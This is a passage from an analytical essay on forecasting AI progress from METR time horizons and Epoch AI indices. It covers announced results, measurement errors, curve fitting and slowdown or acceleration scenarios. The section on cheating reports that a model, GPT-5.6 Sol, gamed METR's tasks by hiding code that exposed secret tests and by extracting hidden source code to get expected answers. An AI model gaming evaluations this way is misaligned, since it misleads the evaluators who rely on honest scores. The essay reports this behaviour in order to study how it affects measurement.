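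The most recent case is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Some pairs of spaces can be stretched into each other without tearing, but only with a kink or crease somewhere. The conjecture was that this never happens with the four-dimensional sphere. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI presented a disproof by an internal model, based on "exotic" spheres that can be stretched into the ordinary one, but not smoothly. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that there are two separate proofs, one of which builds on tools that she and two colleagues had developed. The other uses objects called monopoles and comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof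 that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the check did not cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

Luck is a weaker explanation here than it was for the unit distance problem, because finding a candidate sphere isn't enough. As GeekRadar explains, a proof has to rule out every possible smooth match between the candidate and the ordinary sphere. Mathematicians do this by finding a quantity that would be equal if the two matched and showing that it differs. The result therefore raises the lower bound on the internal frontier in mathematics by more than another counterexample found by search would.

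The announced result gives much less information about timing. OpenAI didn't name the model, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a later release is the same one. If the public gets comparable ability as quickly as it got Astra, that would happen in early January 2027. A delay like the one after the Olympiad result would push that to about June. These are only two precedents, and the lab might never release this model.

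These cases suggest that customers are more likely to get an announced ability soon if it came from a general-purpose model at a price they could afford. OpenAI described both the Olympiad model and the unit distance model as general-purpose, and the unit distance run was probably cheap. The o3 preview, by contrast, had trained on the benchmark's public examples, and its highest score took more than a thousand samples per task.

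### How to plot an announced result

An announced result should have its own symbol on a graph, such as a hollow circle, so that readers don't mistake it for a standard score. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize similarly kept o3 labelled as a preview on its leaderboard while the model's cost was uncertain.

The circle belongs at the date of the announcement. The lab had a model that could do the task by then, and perhaps well before, but outsiders usually don't know when it first succeeded. The true curve for the internal frontier therefore passes through the circle or above it. The circle shouldn't be moved to the expected release date, because the result is evidence about an internal model and the new position would only be a guess about a public one.

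The label should record the computing used, in samples, tokens and cost, with "unknown" for any figure the lab doesn't give. Without that information, a reader could mistake the 12-point gap between o3's two preview scores for progress, although both came from the same model in the same month. The label should also record any human help and the number of problems tried.

A forecaster shouldn't include an announced result from an unreleased model when fitting a line to standard scores. Suppose four public models came out at four-month intervals over a year, each with twice the time horizon of the one before. On the day of the last release, a lab announces a time horizon four times as long as that model's, achieved with many attempts and a lot of computing. Including this result in an ordinary straight-line fit shortens the estimated doubling time from 4.0 months to 3.0, and makes the forecast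 for public models six months later about two and a half times too high.

Most mathematical results can't be placed on the vertical axis. The unit distance problem was open for 80 years, but it wasn't an 80-year task, because for most of that time few people tried to disprove the conjecture. Nobody knows how long a skilled mathematician would have needed after choosing the right approach. Such results are better marked as events along the time axis.

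An announced score can show that a forecast is too low but not that it is too high, since the lab may have a better model that it hasn't mentioned. If a trend line, shifted to allow for the release lag, puts the best internal model at 60% on a benchmark and a lab announces 75% under the same test conditions, the forecast is too low. If the lab instead used 172 times the usual computing to reach 75%, the forecast could still be right.

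## Errors in the plotted scores

Even when an evaluator tests a public model under standard conditions, the score can be wrong. An error that affects every model equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If every time horizon is 30% too high, a six-month forecast is also 30% too high, but the predicted growth rate is right. An error that grows as models improve changes the slope. Suppose horizons really double every 3.6 months, and the scores drift from accurate to 30% too high over a year. The plotted doubling time is then 3.2 months, and the forecast gets worse the further ahead it goes.

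### Too few long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. The revision that created this set raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But Claude Opus 4.6, released a week later, was near the top of the range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, whose interval was 8.5 to 55 hours.

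At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers 13 months of progress, and the one for Mythos Preview covers almost 10. The Mythos Preview interval lies entirely inside the Opus 4.6 interval, so the intervals alone don't show which model is better.

METR computes these intervals by resampling. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, repeating some and leaving others out, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A mid-level model has many tasks on both sides of the point where it succeeds half the time, so leaving a few out hardly changes the result. For Opus 4.6, a handful of long tasks determine where that point falls, so the horizon rises sharply if a draw leaves out several that the model failed. The upper ends of both intervals, 66 and 55 hours, are longer than any task in the set, so they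 come purely from extending the curve.

That extension depends heavily on the curve's steepness. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, the longest available. The logistic curve then falls to 50% at about 10 hours if its slope $\beta$ is 1, and at about 27 hours if the slope is 0.5.

Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses, which makes recent estimates noisier still. Other sets of tasks also give imprecise estimates. The earlier study *Think Fast* measured what models can do without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on those tasks. Astra came close to saturating them, so the estimate of its time horizon ranges from eight minutes to an hour.

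Wide intervals push a forecast upwards when the forecaster fits only record-setting models, though they don't favour either direction by themselves. Suppose two models have the same true horizon, and each is measured with a random error whose 95% range is a factor of two either way. The higher of the two scores will be about 22% too high on average, and it is more likely to set a record. As the errors grow, this bias grows too and tilts the line upwards.

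### The March 2026 correction and other ways to fit the curve

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. According to METR's account, the computer had been looking for the curve that maximised

$$C \cdot L - \beta^2$$

where $L$ measures how well the curve fits the model's results. The second term penalises steep curves, and with $C$ set to 10 the penalty was large enough to matter. It made every curve slightly too shallow. That tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so the trend line was a little too steep. METR raised $C$ to 100,000, which in effect removes the penalty. The horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, or about one month of progress at the recent pace, and those of older models changed less.

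The same METR analysis tried other defensible choices, and most of them also lowered recent horizons. One problem is that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, yet models occasionally fail them. A few such failures force the fit to choose a shallower curve, which then crosses 50% later. When the analyst replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. (The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.)

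The table shows how several changes affect the score of Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive model because it was closest to the edge of the task set. The last column converts each drop into months, using a 3.6-month doubling time.

| Choice | 50% time horizon | Drop in months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12 hours | – |
| Successes on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours | 1.5 |
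| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 2.3 |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 2.7 |
| Private tasks and correction for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.2 |

Changing the shape of the fitted curve can lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR tested how well each shape predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. An ordinary logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, which suggests that the noise from estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

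METR suspects that the private-task result mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from a few machine-learning tasks that involve optimising something, at which the model is unusually good. About 15% of the tasks are public, and a lab could train on them, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. Removing the public tasks changed most other models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%.

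Errors in task lengths are more worrying for a forecast because they affect the strongest models most. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. With that much noise, METR will have overestimated the length of many of the tasks that look longest, and a model that passes them gets too much credit. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise, recording how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This method is shaky, and METR's rough estimate is that the correction would lower frontier models' horizons by 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

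Other corrections go the opposite way. METR estimates a task's length from the people who finished it and ignores those who failed, who would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. In that analysis, a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

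This makes sense because all models attempt the same tasks. If METR has overestimated the length of most tasks, every horizon is too long but the slope stays the same. Similarly, after METR's January revision, a trend that combined the new scores with old ones for the earliest models had the same 196-day doubling time as the original. One bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test might change the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured times for those tasks are shorter than the people who did the easy tasks would have needed. The newest models' horizons would then be too short, and progress would be faster than the graph shows.

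### Missing and late scores

The top of the graph is usually out of date. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the wait after a release is often longer. Its update log shows that it added Opus 4.6 about two weeks after release, Mythos Preview about a month after Anthropic announced it, and GPT-5.2 almost two months after OpenAI released it. In January 2026, the graph included neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3 Pro.

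Treating the highest plotted score as today's public frontier underestimates the frontier when newer models haven't been scored yet. If that score is two months behind and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the true public frontier is about 1.5 times as high. This error adds to the gap caused by the release lag. Late scores don't distort the slope once they arrive, because METR plots them at the model's release date.

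Skipped models are a bigger problem if METR skips the strongest ones, because the trend line would then be too low and too flat. This could happen because METR's policy is to publish a public model's horizon once it has an estimate it is confident in, and on a saturated set of tasks, such an estimate is hardest to get for the best models. METR also skips models because it has limited staff and gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI.

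### Weak tools and small budgets

An evaluator measures a model together with its scaffold and a compute limit, and either can lower the score. A model that can't run its own code, or that loses track of its earlier steps because the scaffold handles memory badly, may fail a task it could otherwise do. A token limit lowers scores most on long tasks, which tend to need the most work. Suppose a model could complete 70% of 16-hour tasks with enough tokens, but the limit stops half of the attempts that would have succeeded. The model scores 35%, and the fitted horizon drops below 16 hours even though the model is no less able.

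METR adjusts the scaffold on practice tasks and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. Labs know their own models better than METR does, and OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

Too little effort by evaluators always makes a score too low, but it distorts the trend only if the shortfall changes. If evaluators measure 80% of every model's true horizon, the slope is right. If they improve from 60% to 90% over a year, the line gains 0.58 of a doubling that didn't come from better models, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months would be plotted as 3.1. If newer models instead need larger budgets than evaluators can provide, the line will flatten while the models keep improving.

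### Cheating and training for the test

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, for instance, the model hid code that revealed the contents of the task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold.

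An invented example shows how much the treatment of cheating matters. A model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. The assumed slope is 0.7.

| Treatment of the three cheating attempts | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70% | 37 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 21 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 11 hours |

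None of these ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a success overstates what the model can do without cheating, but counting it as a failure may understate this, since the model might have solved the task if cheating hadn't been easier. The prompts in the scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats, according to METR, so two evaluators with the same rules could get different results. Reviewers can only re-score the cheating they find, so if newer models cheat more or hide it better, undetected cheating will make the trend too steep.

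Training aimed at a benchmark also raises scores, even when the model doesn't cheat during the test. A lab can train a model on similar tasks without having seen the benchmark's own, and this is easiest when a computer can mark the answers. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, but warns that these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which labs have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to check automatically. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which uses machine-learning problems without access to outside tools. Recent training hasn't focused on that format, but Epoch AI also had too little early data to be sure of detecting a change.

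This matters less for a forecast of the same scores a few months ahead, because labs will probably keep training for programming and mathematics, so the scores should keep rising. The forecast becomes too high when someone applies it to work that labs can't train for as easily.

### METR's November 2026 update

By the autumn METR needed harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues added some that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that were more open-ended. On the long tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

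The new figure doesn't fit well with the older scores. An increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 27 hours about nine months later implies a doubling time of almost eight months, more than twice METR's own estimate. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest figure in the table of alternative estimates, the doubling time would be 3.9 months. But the new tasks may also be harder for AI than old ones of the same length, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the lower figure was right. It is still a good reason not to draw a trend line between scores on different sets of tasks.

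Models did worse where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and the METR researchers who scored the proposals considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

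Models improved on these tasks too. Newer ones such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such grades are hard to convert into a doubling time, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the weak results.

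### Clean tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. METR's tasks are poorly suited to supporting that conclusion because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR itself found that models do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

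Results from actual workplaces are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also found in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original ones.

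In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates METR-style time horizons at an 80% success rate. These estimates are 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts Epoch index scores into time horizons in a range where METR's own tasks give little guidance.

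If the gap were constant, real work would follow the same trend 18 months later. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph would predict. If that continues, forecasts of useful work based on METR's slope will overshoot by more each month. Four months is a short period, though, and employees may give better models messier work, which would hide some of the improvement.

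### Whether "faster" means anything

Gregory Lewis, who has written about AI measurement as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, makes a more basic objection. Each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming, but Lewis argues that no scale of AI capability has units that represent equal amounts of improvement. Without such units, the scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so they can't show that progress is speeding up.

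Lewis takes the time horizon numbers literally and gets an odd result. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719, so a single version update would have added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress combined. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth has more to do with people than with AI. The time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so a model whose ability rises steadily will complete exponentially longer tasks. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen roughly in a straight line since 2024, with each extra six percentage points corresponding to about one doubling of the time horizon.

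Nguyen and Fithian found that the scale itself is uneven in a related way. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The Epoch index doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks, but it has to assume the shape of the curve that links ability to scores. Other shapes can fit the data about as well but give different distances between models. If each benchmark may have its own shape, the data determine little more than the models' order. Lewis also points out that researchers design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These benchmarks were about 1.5 times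 as good as older ones at telling similar models apart, which could make steady progress look like an acceleration.

METR's graph sped up at about the same time, but Lewis doubts that this is independent confirmation. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single actions, and most of the rest involve many steps. If a task has $n$ steps and a model completes each with probability $p$, independently, it succeeds with probability

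$$p^n$$

When $p$ rises from 95% to 97%, the score on single actions goes up by two points, but the score on 20-step tasks goes from 36% to 54%. As models finish the easy tasks and start on the longer ones, their measured progress could speed up even if their reliability at each step keeps improving at the same rate. Lewis presents this only as a possible explanation.

The best reply is that a forecast of a defined score doesn't need equal units. Take the question of whether a public model will exceed 40 hours on METR's current tasks by June. For a horizon $H$ and any increasing function $f$,

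$$P(H > 40) = P\big(f(H) > f(40)\big)$$

so the answer is the same on an ordinary axis, a logarithmic one or any other that keeps the models in order. The forecaster needs only a regular pattern in past scores and a reason to expect it to continue. A straight line on a logarithmic axis can provide the pattern whether or not each doubling is an equal step in "true" ability.

The reply holds only while the test stays the same. If METR replaces its tasks, or models move from a stretch of easy tasks to a harder one, the pattern can break even if the pace of research hasn't changed. The reply also doesn't defend claims about that pace. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 assumes that every point on the company's index represents the same amount of improvement. If a point at the top represents less improvement than a point lower down, the true acceleration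 is smaller than 1.9, but a forecast of Anthropic's next score could still be accurate.

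## Which line to extend

Even with perfect scores, a forecaster has to decide which line to draw through them. METR has at different times put the doubling time at about seven months, about four months and 3.6 months. Much of the change came from the period METR fitted and the tasks it used, rather than from steady acceleration.

### Three doubling times from METR

The seven-month figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, who got 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Their paper also gave a faster line of 143 days for models from 2024 alone. The newest model, o3, was far enough above the long-run line that chance would produce such a gap only about six times in a thousand. The same method gave about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. Kwa and colleagues suspected that this benchmark's time labels understated how long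 its easier tasks take, which would make the line too steep.

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for its old and revised task sets, with three different starting years:

| First year in the fit | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 89 days (2.9 months) |

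The figure of "about four months" corresponds to the 131 days in this table. Starting in 2023 instead of 2019 took 31 days off the doubling time, and the revised tasks took off another 34. (METR re-tested only some of the models, which may also have made a small difference.)

The new tasks steepened the line because they lowered older models' scores and raised newer models' scores. The time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two columns measure slightly different trends. The March correction, described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), hardly changes the slope, because a 20% cut at the right-hand end of the line would lengthen the 131-day figure by only about six days.

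Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, based on newer models and METR's longer new tasks. But METR had already got 3.6 months in January by fitting the old tasks from 2024 onwards, and the revised tasks gave 2.9. The change from four months to 3.6 is therefore poor evidence that progress in public models sped up during 2026. The figures better support the simpler conclusion that the pace roughly doubled around 2024 and has stayed high.

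### Long and short fitting windows

A long fitting window averages the current pace with an older one. METR's long-run estimate of the doubling time fell only from 207 to 196 days between the original paper and January 2026, even though the models added in between improved much faster. A short window avoids this problem but contains few models, so a single unusual score can change the slope.

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a fitted slope makes this trade-off precise. If $\sigma$ is the typical distance of the dots from the line and $t_i$ are the release dates, with average $\bar t$, then

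$$\text{standard error of the slope} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

Suppose that a record-setting model comes out every three months, the true doubling time is four months, and results scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of half a doubling. With 12 models, two standard errors either way give doubling times from 3.6 to 4.5 months. With six models, the range is 3.0 to 5.9 months. Halving the number of models nearly triples the standard error because it also shortens the period they cover.

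Real estimates vary by about as much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kwa and colleagues had estimated 143 days for 2024 models. A forecaster could conclude that progress sped up by a third between the two years, or hardly at all, depending on which 2024 figure they used.

The fitting window matters far more than most of the measurement problems. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. On METR's revised tasks, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half.

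The easy range that Nguyen and Fithian identified, between two and 30 minutes, can't explain the acceleration. Models should move through that range quickly, which could also create a false bend, but progress was faster after they had left it. On the old tasks, the record rose from 5.4 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, doubling about every eight months. It then reached 289 minutes in November 2025, doubling about every four months.

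### The April 2024 breakpoint

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its own index, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, only 17 of which had set a record. It fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

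At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the early slope corresponds to a doubling every 7.2 months and the later slope to one every 3.9 months. These are close to METR's long-run and recent figures. Epoch AI applied the same kind of fit to METR's data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Two lines that can bend anywhere will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two scores that penalise extra parameters. Apart from constants, these are

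$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and $k$ is the number of parameters. Lower is better. The bent line won on both, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. The AIC difference corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the bend.

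Those odds are too generous because Epoch AI chose the breakpoint after seeing the data. If progress had been perfectly steady apart from noise, a test for a bend at one date fixed in advance would give a false alarm 5% of the time. Trying many dates and keeping the best raises that rate to 14% if the search is equivalent to three independent tests, and to 40% if it is equivalent to ten. Neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit, so 5,000 candidates are equivalent to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests. The search also tends to exaggerate the change of slope, because the chosen date tends to be the one where the two sides differ most.

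The formulas count the breakpoint as one parameter, however many dates the search tried. If it should count as three, the bent line's AIC rises to 47.6 and the odds in its favor fall from 13:1 to less than 2:1. Its BIC rises to 52.7, which is higher than the single straight line's.

Epoch AI also repeated the whole search on 2,000 random resamples of its data. The bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. The middle 90% of the breakpoints ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. These ranges show the uncertainty better than a single date and ratio. But every resample comes from data that already contain the bend, so resampling can't show how often steady progress would produce one by chance. Measuring that would require simulating steady progress and running the same search on the results.

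### Eight curves on later data

A better test is how well each curve predicts scores it was not fitted to. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI ran this test with eight curves on four measures of capability: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
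| Straight | $a+bt$ | Constant |
| Split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise | Straight, with at most one bend | Constant before and after the bend |
| Log-augmented | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises, at a rate that depends on $p$ |
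| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at the date $t_0$ |

In this table, a straight line for METR's data means steady doubling, because the scores are already logarithms. The exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest scores, then measured its errors on later ones. It repeated this test, adding one score to the fit each time, until it ran out of data. For its own index, the first fit used scores up to June 2024. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit, which is a natural length for a short-range forecast.

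The split curve did best on every measure except WeirdML, where a single straight line did better. Reasoning models had both jumped ahead and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI then dropped individual scores, or blocks of them, to see whether the ranking changed. It counted any curve that beat the top one in at least 5% of these trials among the "best-performing" curves. On each measure that showed acceleration, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

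The split was made with hindsight. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and only later results showed that they belonged on a separate line, so a forecaster choosing a curve that August could not have picked this one. The test shows that the split describes the change well, but not that forecasters would have spotted it in time.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the time horizons alone can't show which curve is right. It treats human task times as exactly known, which makes its uncertainty ranges too narrow, so the right curve is probably even less certain than the paper suggests.

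### The trend in September 2026

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found a trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On these trend lines, reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the rest. This jump helps to explain why the earlier analysis put its breakpoint in April 2024, before any reasoning model existed. Two lines that have to meet can't include a jump, so the steeper one has to start earlier to make up for it. Epoch AI's two trend lines cross in about February 2024 if extended backwards, seven months before the first reasoning models.

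The later data also support the faster slope. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025. At 15.5 points a year, the record would have reached 162.7 by 9 June 2026, while at 8.3 it would have reached 159.2. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5.

No model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, when the trend line stood at about 165.2. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about two points below the line, which is well within the normal scatter. Neither set a record, so neither affected the slope. This is a weakness of fitting only record-setters, because when progress stalls, the line keeps its old slope until a model sets a new record.

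The line reaches 170 points on 1 January 2027, and Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-setter on that date is 166 to 176. That 10-point range equals almost nine months of progress at 14 points a year.

### What a wrong choice costs

Starting from a five-hour time horizon, METR's three doubling times give these forecasts:

| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
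| 7 months | 6.7 hours | 9.1 hours | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 8.4 hours | 14 hours | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | 8.9 hours | 16 hours | 50 hours |

If the true doubling time is $d_1$ months and the forecaster uses $d_2$, then after $s$ months the true horizon differs from the forecast by a factor of

$$2^{\,s\left(\frac{1}{d_1}-\frac{1}{d_2}\right)}$$

If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, a forecast that assumes seven months will be too low by a factor of 1.3 after three months, 2 after about seven and a half months, and 3.1 after a year. Choosing between four months and 3.6 hardly matters, because the forecasts differ by only 26% even after a year.

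For a three-month forecast, an error in the starting score can easily matter more than the choice of line. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 times the lower end, while the longest three-month forecast in the table is only 1.3 times the shortest.

Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours, which is what a four-month doubling time gives after a year, so she treated a continuation of the recent trend as an optimistic case.

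### The case for a slowdown

Reinforcement learning was part of the change that came with reasoning models. Labs could increase it quickly at first because it used little of their computing power. In the notes on its data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much computing power as pretraining. For Grok 4, which xAI released three months later, the estimate is between 10% and 100%.

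Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 10. Raising spending on reinforcement learning tenfold brings the total from 110 to 200, or 1.8 times as much. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1,100, or 5.5 times the previous total. If a lab's training budget triples every year, the first tenfold increase takes about six months and the second takes about 19. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, progress from reinforcement learning will slow to about a third of its former speed.

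This argument is sound, but reinforcement learning may have contributed too little for progress to slow dramatically when its scaling runs out. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that scaling up this training could produce eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5 was released that month, and its time horizon was measured then at a little over two hours. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps despite the extra training. Grok 4 scored about the same as o3 on Epoch AI's index, although it may have used a much larger share of reinforcement learning.

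Labs may also have room to use more computing in training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about $5\times10^{26}$ operations to train, while Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than a fifth of that. Better algorithms could get more from each unit of computing.

If the slowdown comes, the doubling time will probably return gradually to about seven months. METR's 3.6-month estimate shows no sign of this by November 2026. The slower growth that Naam points to in OpenAI's internal work is a reason to doubt what the METR line measures, not a reason to expect the line to flatten.

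### The case for further acceleration

AI could also speed up its own development. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop: more capable models do more research work, this work increases the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable models. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each step increases the next.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace made Davidson much more confident that better models add a lot of research labour. It changed his mind less about whether that labour can keep increasing total research effort, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. He thinks a doubling without a bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits progress, but the limit could still appear later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so labs would have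 to wait for bigger training runs to benefit from them.

The choice of line matters as much for the most aggressive forecasts, from Lifland and colleagues, as it does for METR's graph. They estimate when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations in which AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The date moves later if they also require a factor of 1.2 in May, because the growth between the two months is then less steep.

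A forecaster shouldn't double the pace of the public line because of what METR found at Anthropic. Some of the models behind the 3.6-month estimate already benefited from AI-assisted research, so doubling the pace would count part of the acceleration twice. And any further speed-up inside labs will reach public scores only after the release lag.

Starting again from five hours, with a 3.6-month doubling time at the outset, the competing views give these forecasts:

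| What happens to the pace | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| It falls steadily to a seven-month doubling time over the year | 8.6 hours | 14 hours | 29 hours |
| It stays the same | 8.9 hours | 16 hours | 50 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 8.9 hours | 17 hours | 72 hours |
| It rises steadily to twice its starting level over the year | 9.6 hours | 21 hours | 160 hours |

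The three-month forecasts are so close that one model's score couldn't show which view was right. The highest forecast is about one and a half times the lowest at six months, and more than five times the lowest at a year. Up to six months ahead, extending the recent straight line is a reasonable default, because it has predicted new scores well and a gradual change in either direction would have little time to build up. By twelve months, the forecast depends heavily on whether the limits on reinforcement learning or the help from AI researchers matter more.

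## How past extrapolations and forecasts turned out

The best evidence on which trend line to extend comes from forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Some are back-tests, in which a researcher fits a method only to early data and scores it on later data. Others were published before anyone knew the outcome.

### Comparing forecasts with simple rules

Whether a ten-point miss is good or bad depends on how far the score moved. Forecasters therefore compare a method with rules that take no skill: the score stays where it is, the long-run trend continues, or the recent trend continues. For time horizons, it is convenient to measure the error in doublings:

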